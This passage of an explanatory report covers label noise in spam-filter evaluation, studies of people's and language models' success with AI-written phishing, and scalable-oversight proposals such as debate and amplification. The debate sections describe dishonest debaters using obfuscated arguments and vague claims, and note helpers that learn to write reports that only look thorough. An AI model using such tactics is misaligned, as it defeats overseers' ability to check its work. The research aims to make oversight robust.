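One weakness is that filters helped make the expert labels. If the filters that the TREC organisers used in 2005 all misclassified a message, no human judge reviewed it, and a new filter that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

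### How good is the best filter?

The error formula gives another estimate of the filter's true error. If labellers are wrong 5.2% of the time and the measured error is 6.76%, the true error should be (6.76 − 5.2) ÷ (1 − 0.104), or about 1.7%. This is close to the 1.82% from the expert labels but about twice the 0.85% from the fused labels.

To make the fused labels, Cormack and Kołcz converted each filter's score for a message into an estimate of the odds that it was spam. A simple learning program then weighted these estimates and added them up. Nobody had to read the messages, which makes the method attractive to e-mail providers that can't show private mail to outsiders.

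The fused labels may make the filters look more accurate than they are. All 17 filters judge a message by its text alone, so they may share mistakes, and those mistakes would then count as correct under the fused labels. Cormack and Kołcz raise this possibility themselves and call it "group think". They think it mainly affects the size of the reported error rates.

But the 1.7% could also be too high, because the 5.2% estimate of voters' error assumes that all messages are equally easy to judge. Suppose instead that voters get 40% of the hardest 5% of messages wrong and 4.2% of the rest. Two votes would still disagree on 10% of messages, but the average voter's error would be 6.0%. The formula then gives a true error of about 0.9% for the filter, provided that the filter's mistakes don't fall mainly on the hard messages.

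Before making the fused labels, Cormack and Kołcz said only that the true error was probably between 0.9% and 3.6%, a range entirely below the voters' 5.2%.

The choice of labels can also change which filter looks best. Another common measure is how often a filter gives a random good message a higher spam score than a random spam message. On this measure, the winning filter ranked eighth with the expert labels, with an error of 0.30%, but first with the fused labels, with an error of 0.041%.

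Cormack and Kołcz repeated the exercise with 11 filters on 198,574 messages from a large e-mail provider. Here the recipients had labelled their own mail, so no one had to guess whether a stranger had an airline account. Switching from the recipients' labels to fused ones lowered every filter's measured error by roughly two to four percentage points. We would expect this drop if the recipients had made many random errors, but this mail has no expert labels to confirm that they did.

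### Ranking two filters with a judge who is worse than both

A developer who only wants to know which of two filters is better doesn't need their error rates. Cormack and Kołcz used a method called adjudicated differential comparison, which works like this:

1. Run both filters on the same mail and set aside every message on which they agree.
2. On each message that remains, one filter must be right and the other wrong.
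3. Show these messages to a judge who doesn't know which filter said what, or look them up in an independent set of labels.
4. Count how often the judge sides with each filter, and use a sign test to check whether the difference could be luck. This is the same calculation as testing whether a coin is fair.

If filter A gets 1,000 of 100,000 messages wrong and filter B gets a different 2,000 wrong, they disagree on 3,000 messages, and A is right about 2,000 of these. A judge who is right about 80% of the disputed messages would side with A 1,600 times when A is right and 200 times when A is wrong. She would therefore favor A 1,800 times and B 1,200 times, far too large a gap to be chance. If she also gets 5% of the undisputed mail wrong, she makes about 5,450 mistakes in total, more than five times as many as A, but she still ranks the two filters correctly.

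In general, if the judge is right with probability q on disputed messages and A is right on a share w of them, then

share of decisions for A = ½ + 2(q − ½)(w − ½)

When q is above one half, the better filter gets the majority. A judge who is right 55% of the time would side with A about 1,550 times out of 3,000, which could still be chance, so the developer would need more messages. If q is below one half, the method picks the worse filter, and adding messages makes the wrong answer look more certain.

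The training votes and the expert labels disagreed on 5,535 of the messages that Cormack and Kołcz studied. The second votes matched the expert labels on 4,068 of these and the training votes on 1,467, so the experts were a better guide to public opinion than the training votes were. The researchers also compared all 136 pairs of filters. They found statistically significant differences in nearly nine in ten pairs using the second votes, and in about eight in ten using the expert labels. Both ranked the same filter first, and none of the differences between the two rankings was statistically significant.

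So labels that are wrong 5% of the time were good enough to rank filters that are wrong far less often. This weakens the claim that less capable judges can't measure which system is better. But the judge must still be right more often than not about the messages the filters disagree on, and may not be when those messages are convincing forgeries.

### Truth by majority

Cormack and Kołcz also compared their best filter with the expert labels, using the second votes as the standard. The filter did better, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 3 times in 1,000. A filter trained by the public thus seems to have spotted spam better than the experts did.

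It shows something narrower than that. Spam is hard to define, and Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, had noted that the usual definitions are circular and rely on what the sender and recipient intend. He and Kołcz avoided this problem by defining the true label as the majority opinion of an imaginary, infinitely large crowd of SpamOrHam voters. Under this definition, voters make only random errors, because whatever most of them would choose is correct. If most people accept the PayPal fraud, it counts as good mail, and the expert who calls it spam is wrong.

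Voters do share some opinions that differ from the experts'. If each voter had disagreed with the expert labels independently and at random, both votes would have contradicted the expert label on about 380 messages. Both did on 1,467. Some of these must be expert mistakes like the alumni message. Others may be frauds that fool most people, or messages that many people find hard to judge. Voters were also more likely to call mail spam when the experts had labeled it good (10.5%) than to accept mail the experts had labeled spam (4.2%).

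A filter trained on votes can learn these habits, and they raise its score when it is tested on more votes from the same crowd. It therefore beat the experts at predicting votes, which the experts had never tried to do. The drop from 6.9% to 1.82% is much stronger evidence of better sorting, because the experts' labels didn't come from the crowd that trained the filter.

### Human mistakes and random ones

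Sculley and Cormack (2008) found in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* that wrong labels could harm or even break the best filters of the time. The fixes they tried worked against artificial mistakes spread evenly at random, but real users' mistakes remained difficult to handle.

A year later, Cormack and Kołcz disputed this, arguing that errors in the scoring labels had made the earlier paper's best-performing filter, a support vector machine with strong regularisation, look worse than it was. When scored against the fused labels, filters trained on human votes did about as well as the earlier paper had reported for filters trained on labels with artificial mistakes.

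The correction depends on the fused labels, so the worry about group think applies to it too. If voters share a mistake and every filter learns it, the fused labels will contain it, and human mistakes will look as harmless as random ones. *Genre-Based Decomposition of Email Class Noise* (Kolcz and Cormack, 2009), by the same two researchers, showed that errors in spam labels can depend substantially on a message's content, and that sorting mail by genre helps to locate them.

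Both findings can be true. People may mislabel airline offers and e-cards more often than personal letters, and such uneven mistakes distort the scores before they distort the training. The dispute over the 2008 results fits that pattern, since the apparent failure to learn was at least partly due to faulty scoring.

### A filter in the labeller's place

Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, trained filters entirely on the verdicts of another filter. Researchers later tried the same teacher-student arrangement with language models. A program's mistakes always have a cause, but when the cause lies in information the student filter isn't given, the mistakes are effectively random for it.

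They used three existing filters as teachers. One was a commercial desktop program that stores fingerprints of reported spam and checks whether a new message nearly matches one. Another was the built-in filter of a large webmail service. The third was SpamAssassin, which combines blacklists and similar sources with rules about the text of a message. The table gives the share of spam each filter missed, with every student's cut-off set to lose as much good mail as its teacher did.

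| Teacher | Teacher alone | Naive Bayes student | Logistic regression student | Naive Bayes combined with teacher | Filter with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop program | 6.64% | 0.29% | 5.98% | 0.25% | 0.04% (simulated user) |
| Webmail filter | 0.81% | 0.14% | 1.03% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| SpamAssassin | 16.70% | 18.86% | 31.36% | 9.13% | 0.65% |

The desktop program often misses a spam message because nobody has reported it yet, which can't be inferred from the message's wording. Naive Bayes, a method close to Graham's, models spam and good mail separately. When trained on the desktop program's verdicts, it learned what spam generally looks like and caught most of the spam the program had missed.

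Logistic regression instead learns whichever features best separate the mail its teacher labeled spam from the rest, and these can include features that predict the teacher's mistakes. For example, the address of a blacklisted server appears in the message header, so a student can learn to copy the blacklist, including its gaps. In the desktop test, the logistic regression student reproduced its teacher's errors almost exactly.

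Logistic regression is the better of the two methods when the labels are accurate. Cormack and Mojdeh had expected that weaker learners might make better students here, because they are less able to learn the pattern in a teacher's errors. Charikar and colleagues' inequality also depends on the student being weak in this way.

None of the students alone beat SpamAssassin. Cormack and Mojdeh had predicted that this would be the hardest case, because a student that reads the text can learn SpamAssassin's text rules along with their faults. But adding naive Bayes's score to SpamAssassin's cut the missed spam from 16.70% to 9.13%, so the two evidently made somewhat different mistakes.

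The filters with human feedback did best in every test, though the human did very little work. The messages in the webmail and SpamAssassin tests came from one real person's mailbox. He occasionally checked a folder of uncertain messages, which held 3,843 of the 266,424 messages. In the desktop test, a simulated user accurately labeled at most 1,000 of 123,100 messages. A few good labels on uncertain messages helped far more than a machine's verdicts on every message, but these results can't show how well feedback would work for someone who labels carelessly.

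### Mail on which users disagree

So far, every message has had one correct label, at least in principle. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) discusses mail that doesn't have one, such as newsletters and advertisements from legitimate companies. It cites a survey estimate that two-thirds of users want unsolicited commercial mail from companies they have already dealt with, while the other third consider it spam. The researchers went through 418 Hotmail messages themselves and judged 163 to be grey in this sense.

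The next year, Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured the disagreement on a much larger scale. Hotmail used a polling system like the one in Microsoft's patent to ask more than 200,000 volunteers a day to label a message from their own incoming mail. The researchers took about 2.67 million of these labelled messages and grouped near-identical ones that different people had received. Groups with any disagreement over the label made up 21.2% of all the mail, and groups in which between 20% and 80% of recipients said "spam" made up 8.1%.

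When recipients disagree about a message, a filter that gives them all the same verdict must be wrong for some of them. Chang and colleagues calculated that even a perfect filter of this kind, which always matches the majority's verdict, would be wrong about 1.5% of the time. Their breakdown implies slightly more, since at least one recipient in five dissented on 8.1% of the mail. Both figures are close to the error rates of the best filters researchers were ranking, so a remaining "error" may reflect a difference in taste between recipients.

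Chang and colleagues also tried treating the disagreement as a labelling problem by giving every message in a group the majority's label, first in the training data and then in the test data. Cleaning the training data barely improved the filter, but cleaning the test data made the same filter look much better, even though no user's inbox had changed. They rejected this as a solution because it ignores everybody in the minority, an objection that also applies to defining truth as majority opinion.

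They preferred to give each user a personal cut-off, based only on how much of that person's earlier mail was spam. In a test on mail from senders with a mixed record, with one good message in ten wrongly blocked, this raised the share of spam caught from 38.2% to 60.8%, assuming complete feedback from users. In a simulation where users reported only a fifth of the spam that got through, the share rose from 37% to 43%. According to Microsoft's *Hotmail rolls out features to help deal with gray mail* (2012), the future of spam filtering lay in this kind of personalisation, so that people would receive the bulk mail they wanted.

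### Clicks used to unsubscribe

People also press "report spam" for reasons that have little to do with spam. Yih and colleagues say that users who are tired of a newsletter commonly report it instead of unsubscribing, and that some companies ignore unsubscribe requests. Another reason people avoid unsubscribing, according to Graham-Cumming, is that spammers put fake unsubscribe links in their messages. Anyone who clicks one confirms that the address is in use and gets more spam.

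Such a click does little harm when a filter serves one person, because that person doesn't want the newsletter. But services such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail train shared filters on users' reports, although most users provide very few, as Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) explain in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*. If enough people use the button to get rid of US Airways offers, a shared filter may start to block those offers for customers who want them.

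The lack of a spam report is just as ambiguous. A filter that counts every unreported message as good will learn from mail that people never opened and mail they deleted without reporting. Cormack and Kołcz suspected that such labels have a higher error rate than the 3% to 7% found in studies where people sorted mail on request.

One defence is to track each reporter's reliability. *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, from the security company Cloudmark, describes a service for some 180 million people that weighs reports according to past agreement and disagreement among users. Cloudmark says the service needs only a few reports to recognise a new spam attack. Like the cross-validation in Microsoft's patent, this method can't catch a mistake that most users share.

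Graham-Cumming worried most about fraud. Many filters hold suspected spam in a quarantine folder, where users can rescue good messages. Someone who falls for a phishing message and rescues it labels it as good mail, and the filter may then let more like it through.

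## User studies: whether people can still recognise fraudulent mail

The harm users do by rescuing phishing messages from quarantine depends on how many users make the same mistake. Phishing is fraud that imitates a trusted sender, usually to obtain a password or install malicious software. In 2006, many SpamOrHam voters accepted the fake PayPal message, but they judged most mail correctly. People may no longer do so, because language models write fluent messages without the spelling mistakes that used to give many frauds away.

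### Clicks on AI-written phishing

Most studies count how many people click the link in a simulated phishing message. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) did this with 112 people. Messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4 drew more clicks than ordinary phishing but far fewer than messages that followed a set of expert rules.

A year later the gap between AI and human experts seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups. In the control group, which received ordinary phishing, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for messages from human experts, 54% for fully automated AI messages and 56% for AI messages with some human help.

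*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. Employees received either generic or personally tailored messages, and each kind had a human-written and an AI-written version. The table gives the messages' click rates as a share of delivered mail.

| Study | People | Ordinary phishing | Expert-written | AI-written |
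|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 4.1% | 24.2% | 10.4% |

The rows aren't comparable, because the studies differed in who took part and how. Each group in the 2024 study had only about 25 people, so chance could move a rate of 54% up or down by nearly 20 points. That study is good evidence that targeted messages work better than ordinary ones, but weak evidence that AI had matched experts. In the university trial, the human expert did more than twice as well as the AI, but wrote to only 100 people.

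Generic AI-written messages did no better there than generic human-written ones (3.7% against 4.1%). *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a field study in a large educational organisation, likewise found the two about equally effective. So fluent writing by itself doesn't seem to fool many more people. But AI also makes it easy to personalise messages, which Czybik and colleagues say almost triples the click rate.

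That figure is probably too high. The personalised messages went only to staff with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. About 600 people with public information did receive a generic message, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the subgroup and the message. The plain average of these rates is about 6%, so personalisation raised clicks by less than a factor of two among similar people.

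The 10.4% may understate the rate in real attacks. The researchers used fairly small AI models that they could run on their own computers. The university had also warned everyone that an exercise was coming, and Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

### Clicks and labels

Whether someone clicks a link in a message doesn't show how they would label it. They may click out of habit, without forming any opinion about the message, or not click because they never opened it. So a 10% click rate doesn't mean that the other 90% recognised the fraud, let alone that they would report it.

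To find out how well people label mail, researchers have to ask for a verdict on every message. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 people recruited online in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*. The participants first went through nine tips for spotting phishing and took a short quiz. They then sorted workplace emails that the researchers had written with ChatGPT's help. The results count 146 of these emails.

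Participants classified 82.1% of the messages correctly. They called 25.3% of the phishing messages legitimate and 11.2% of the legitimate ones phishing. All the messages were written with AI assistance, so the study can't show whether people would have done better on human-written fraud.

On average, these labellers were right far more often than wrong, even about phishing. But they made a kind of systematic error that a filter can copy. Each extra warning sign, such as urgent language or an outside sender, cut the odds of a correct verdict on a legitimate message by about a third, but raised them on a phishing message.

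Some messages also fooled most people, which the average doesn't show. Participants correctly judged the two phishing messages on one topic only 41.7% of the time, so at least one of those messages must have fooled a majority, and a majority vote would label it as good mail. Asking participants how confident they were would have helped a little, since their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 70 when they were wrong.

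In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people looked at screenshots of emails without links and rated how suspicious they were on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated AI-written phishing 2.75, slightly less suspicious than genuine mail (about 3), and real phishing 4.44. People who can't tell AI-written fraud from genuine mail can't teach a filter the difference, no matter how many emails they label.

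Some news coverage confuses recognising fraudulent mail with recognising AI writing, which is a different skill because people also use language models to write honest messages. Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*, for example, is about 25 volunteers who could only guess which text messages GPT-4 had written.

Laboratory verdicts are also a flawed guide to real labels because the participants know they are looking for fraud. If one message in 1,000 in a real mailbox were phishing, and users labelled all their mail with the error rates Winokur and colleagues measured, then out of 100,000 messages they would correctly report about 75 frauds and wrongly report about 11,200 legitimate messages. That is about a ninth of their mail, far more than anyone reports in practice. The participants were presumably more suspicious than ordinary users, since nearly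 half the messages they saw were phishing. At work they would raise fewer false alarms and probably miss more fraud.

Experimenters can avoid warning participants by hiding the purpose of the study. Aalto University's *Emotions help explain why people click phishing emails* describes a study in which 41 volunteers were asked to cover for an absent colleague in a simulated office and received a phishing message during the work. This is closer to real life, but it again measures what people do with a message, not how they would label it.

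### Training the labellers

Employers usually try to teach staff to recognise fraudulent mail by sending simulated phishing and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system, over eight months in 2023. The study randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

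Trained employees had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained ones. The difference was statistically significant, but click rates varied far more between messages, from 1.8% for the least successful to 30.8% for the most successful. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

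Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Hundreds avoided the first seven messages and then clicked on the eighth. If reporting works similarly, a service that relies on users with a good record will sometimes rely on people who are about to be fooled.

The effect was small partly because employees spent little time on the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click later than those who had left one unfinished. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because people who finished a plain information page showed no such improvement. But employees had to answer every question to finish the exercise, so those who finished may simply have been more careful already.

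Results from other field trials are mixed on whether training helps. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months, and trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller follow-up in which training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a more encouraging earlier field experiment with 355 students and staff of a university, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing compared with both rule-based training and no training.

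So people can probably learn to recognise more fraud, but the training that employers commonly use has done little to help. To get better labels, it may be more practical to check them than to train the labellers. At the company in *Phishing in Organizations*, an anti-phishing program analysed each message that an employee reported, and the IT department could confirm or overrule the program. This improves the labels for reported mail but misses any fraud that nobody reports.

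### What a program can tell from the text

Winokur and colleagues also trained several simple classifiers on their emails. The best of those that used only the text, including the sender's address and subject line, got 95.9% right, compared with the participants' 82.1%. Another method given the same text got only 75.3%. The classifiers were trained on the correct labels, though, so their scores don't show what a filter could learn from the participants' verdicts. The emails also all came from one production process, so the best classifier may have learned patterns that don't appear in real fraudsters' emails.

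Large language models have improved at this task without any special training set. In 2023, Heiding and colleagues found that they were often slightly less accurate than people. In the 2024 study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well above 90% and caught several harmless-looking messages that people had missed. The journal version of that study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports 97.25% accuracy on 381 emails with no false positives. Even if the real false-positive rate were around 1%, a sample of this size could easily produce none. That rate would be far too high for an email provider, because most of the mail it handles is genuine.

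It is harder to say how long an advantage based on wording will last. In *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, a classifier that used 47 features of writing style told AI-written phishing from legitimate mail with 96% accuracy. But such a classifier may partly be recognising AI writing, which would stop being useful once honest senders use the same models. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, found that some features of the text separated fraudulent from harmless messages well when people had written them, but mostly failed to when language models had. A filter that does well on human-written phishing may therefore miss the AI-written kind.

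### What the provider knows and the reader doesn't

Mail providers don't have to rely on the text. They also check where a message came from, using three standards that work roughly as follows:

- SPF is a public list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, such as a bank's.
- DKIM is a digital signature that ties the message to a domain and reveals whether anyone has altered it on the way.
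- DMARC checks that the domain which passed one of these tests matches the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* lists SPF and DKIM among the requirements for all senders, and DMARC among those for bulk senders. According to the *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail temporarily slows down mail that fails SPF or comes from a server whose address isn't properly registered.

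Providers also see how a sender behaves towards everyone else. In an error message quoted by the messaging company Bird, Gmail tells senders that it has detected an "unusual rate of email" and is limiting it. A single recipient cannot tell that the same server has just sent mail to 50,000 other people.

Gmail also tracks complaints by sender. Google's published ceiling for user-reported spam is 0.3%, or about three reports per 1,000 messages, and Gmail recalculates the rate daily. Suped's *How does Google Postmaster compliance work and what are the volume thresholds* explains that rates above 0.1% already hurt a bulk sender's delivery. A sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below the ceiling for seven consecutive days.

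With a threshold this low, labellers don't have to be good on average. If only five of 1,000 recipients recognise a fraud and report it, the sender is over the limit. But a few people who use the spam button to unsubscribe can also push an honest newsletter over it. Complaint rates are of little use against someone who sends only a few messages from each address.

Finally, providers can visit the links in a message before the recipient does. In two early months of the hospital trial, Microsoft's Office 365 visited links automatically, and Ho and colleagues had to remove its visits from their count of human clicks. Their partners at the hospital also had to set Office 365 not to block the simulated phishing. In two of the months they got the setting wrong for one group of employees, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of that group's messages.

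A commercial filter could stop almost all of a set of messages similar to those that fooled more than half the staff at least once. Ho and colleagues don't say how the filter detected the messages. They came from a large training company's system, which Microsoft may have recognised.

This kind of evidence weakens premise 5 of the original argument, that nobody has an affordable supply of better labels. A failed signature or a link to a fake login page is evidence that doesn't depend on the user's judgement, and a filter can learn from it even when the text fools everyone. But sender checks establish only which domain a message came from, so they won't expose a fraud sent from a colleague's hijacked account or from a domain the fraudster owns.

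The university trial had the opposite result from the hospital's. Czybik and colleagues had their messages bypass the university's commercial spam filter, but when they tested 3,949 of them against it, the filter flagged only one. They think filters could catch such mail once a campaign shows a pattern, such as reused sender names. Somebody must first spot a few of the messages, though, and when each recipient gets a different one, nobody else sees the same text.

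## Proposals for helping the judge, and what has been proved about them

A message tells a bank's customer that a new company now runs the bank's card service, and asks him to confirm his details on the company's website, whose address combines the bank's name with the word "cards". The message has passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, so the owner of the domain in the "From" line did send it. But a labeller who has to mark it as spam or good mail can't tell, even by rereading the text, whether that owner is the bank, a contractor or a fraudster.

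Researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to help such a labeller, whom they call the judge. The methods differ mainly in what the judge still has to check.

### Critiques

One method is to have a model point out possible flaws for the labeller to check. The model might report that the website's address was registered nine days ago, although the message claims the company has run the card service since spring. The labeller might not have thought to compare the dates, but he can look up the registration in a minute.

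To train such a critic, developers need examples with known flaws. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike describes how he and his colleagues at OpenAI made some. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and documented each one, and the researchers used RLHF to train a model to point them out. The model missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but the test bugs were made the same way as the training bugs. It was less clear whether the model's criticism made people better judges.

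Engineers could take real bank notices and swap the link or the phone number. A critic trained on these might spot altered notices very well but still miss a fraud written from scratch.

Planted flaws also help with measurement. The altered copy of a notice is almost certainly worse than the original, even if the engineers don't know whether the original was good mail. This gives them pairs with a known order even when nobody can supply gold labels. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted flaws look natural, and suggests training models to plant subtler ones.

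### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones. With the bank message it would go like this:

1. The labeller splits his question into smaller ones. Who registered the website's address? Does the bank's own site link to it? Where does the form on the page send the details?
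2. A model answers the small questions, and the labeller combines the answers into a verdict.
3. Developers train a new model to reach the same verdict directly.
4. The labeller moves on to a harder question, such as whether one fraudster is behind 5,000 different messages. He can now give the new model pieces as large as the original bank message.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. Developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M), and each improvement in M makes the assisted person better too. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes compares the result to a growing tree of helpers. If every question splits into four smaller ones, five levels of the tree cover 1,024 small questions and ten levels cover more than a million, although nobody works through the whole tree.

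Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on algorithmic problems, where it efficiently learned complex behaviour. That doesn't show that people can split questions about bank mail into smaller ones. If the labeller doesn't think to ask where the form sends the details, he may never find out. A wrong answer to one of the smaller questions can also make every answer that depends on it wrong.

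### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme around reward models like those in RLHF. In the recursive version, as *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, previously trained agents help give feedback on the next, harder task. Only the first agent learns from human feedback alone.

In the bank example, the first helper might summarise domain registration records, and the labeller can check its summaries against the records. The second helper writes full reports on senders, and the labeller rates these while the first helper checks their statements about registration. He then uses the second helper's reports to rate a filter's verdicts on bank mail.

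Amplification trains the next model to copy the assisted labeller, whereas recursive reward modelling trains it to score highly with a reward model that predicts his ratings. A helper trained the second way can therefore find better ways to investigate a sender than he would have thought of, but it can also learn to produce reports that merely look thorough. Overoptimisation is possible at every level, and an error in one helper can affect the ratings that train the next. *AI Alignment* lists the accuracy of the reward model among the method's main challenges, along with preventing deceptive behaviour in the reward model and the agent.

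### Debate

A critique can be wrong too. The new registration date may be innocent if the company has just replaced its website, and somebody then has to point that out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this chain of objections into a game. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss. Both may choose the same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend a false one.

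Suppose Alice calls the message spam because the website is nine days old. Bob calls it good mail and replies that the bank's home page links to the website. Alice answers that the home page Bob quoted is a copy at another address. The labeller only has to open the bank's real site and look for the link. If it is there, Alice loses, even though she was right about the website's age.

The debate covers only one line of argument, because each side picks the point on which it expects to win. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a champion's move was the best, but he can watch two champions play on from it and count the score.

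Developers use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters against each other. After training, they can use the first answer without holding a debate. The method depends on the claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting.

### What a judge can settle in theory

Complexity theory sorts questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. A program runs in polynomial time if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer.

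NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check, even if finding the proof takes far longer. One example is whether some of the 200 payments on an account add up to exactly the sum that a message demands. An adviser who has found the right payments can list them, and the judge only has to add them up.

PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger, but nobody has proved this.

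Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and assumed that the debaters play perfectly.

| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those he can work out himself | P |
| One adviser | Those where a "yes" has a proof he can check | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | Those where Alice has a claim that Bob can't rebut | Σ₂P |
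| Two debaters, polynomially many statements | Those where Alice can answer every objection, and every objection to her answers | PSPACE |

A counting example shows why an opponent helps the judge so much. Suppose the bank says it sent its notice to 5,213 customers, and the mail provider's log lists 1,048,576 deliveries. Alice claims that the log contains 5,300 copies of the notice, which would mean that somebody else sent some of them. Under the rules, she must also state the count for each half of the log. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too, and Bob points to the half with the false count. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

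After 20 rounds a single delivery is left, and the judge reads it. His only other task is to check that Alice's numbers add up. If she told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win. A computer could easily count this log, but doubling its length adds only one round, so the method also works for collections far too large to count. Irving and colleagues' own example was counting prime numbers.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most

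log₂(s) + 3 bits

The judge reads the number of the disputed step, its claimed result and its two inputs, which come to about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. A logarithmic number of bits is provably enough for every question that debate can efficiently settle. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results an analogy and list many ways people could fall short of the ideal judge. The labeller may trust the bank's logo whatever Alice says, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The right verdict may also depend on a dozen weak signs, while the debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent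 can attack exaggerated confidence.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates about physics questions in which people served as debaters and judges. It described remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. To prevent this with AI debaters, the rules keep a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement, and the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. *Debate update* had no remedy for what it called obfuscated arguments.

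Suppose the bank message is a fraud, and Bob defends it with 1,000 small claims about the bank's contractors, servers and certificates. The labeller can check any one of them in a few minutes. Bob's argument needs all 1,000 to be true, and exactly one is false. Alice has learned from thousands of similar messages that this one is a fraud, but she doesn't know which claim is false. The labeller has a 1% chance of finding it if he checks ten claims at random, and a 10% chance if he checks 100.

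Now suppose the message is genuine, all of Bob's claims are true, and Alice dishonestly insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. To the labeller, this debate looks almost the same as the other one. He can't always side with whoever doubts a long argument, because honest arguments can be long too.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater who says that it has none picks a number X and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. A quick mathematical test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. But an opponent who could always tell which claim was false could factor the number.

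They don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it is well known that finding factors is harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to recognise, and they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. To construct one, the debater picks a claim that an honest person might make and that has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues from this claim to his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, he is either defending a true claim or has many false claims he can use to support his answer, and he needn't know which.

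This greatly weakens the theoretical result. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only for problems in a class called MA, which resembles NP except that the judge may use random choices in checking the proof and has a small chance of error. A single adviser who writes out the whole proof can establish the same conclusions. Barnes and Christiano think amplification may have a similar limit.

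They also point out that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they can prove step by step to a layperson. Much of what a spam filter learns is similarly hard to prove, because it comes from patterns in many messages.

### Two replies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a careful person could judge. The opponent checks every step and points to a faulty one, and the labeller judges only that step. In the bank example, Alice would go through all 1,000 claims and find the false one.

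They proved that the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. To train a model that drafts legal contracts, for example, developers would show a rater the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The proofs also cover a rater who doesn't always give the same verdict on the same step. The debaters predict his judgements from what they have already learned, so he only has to make the final checks.

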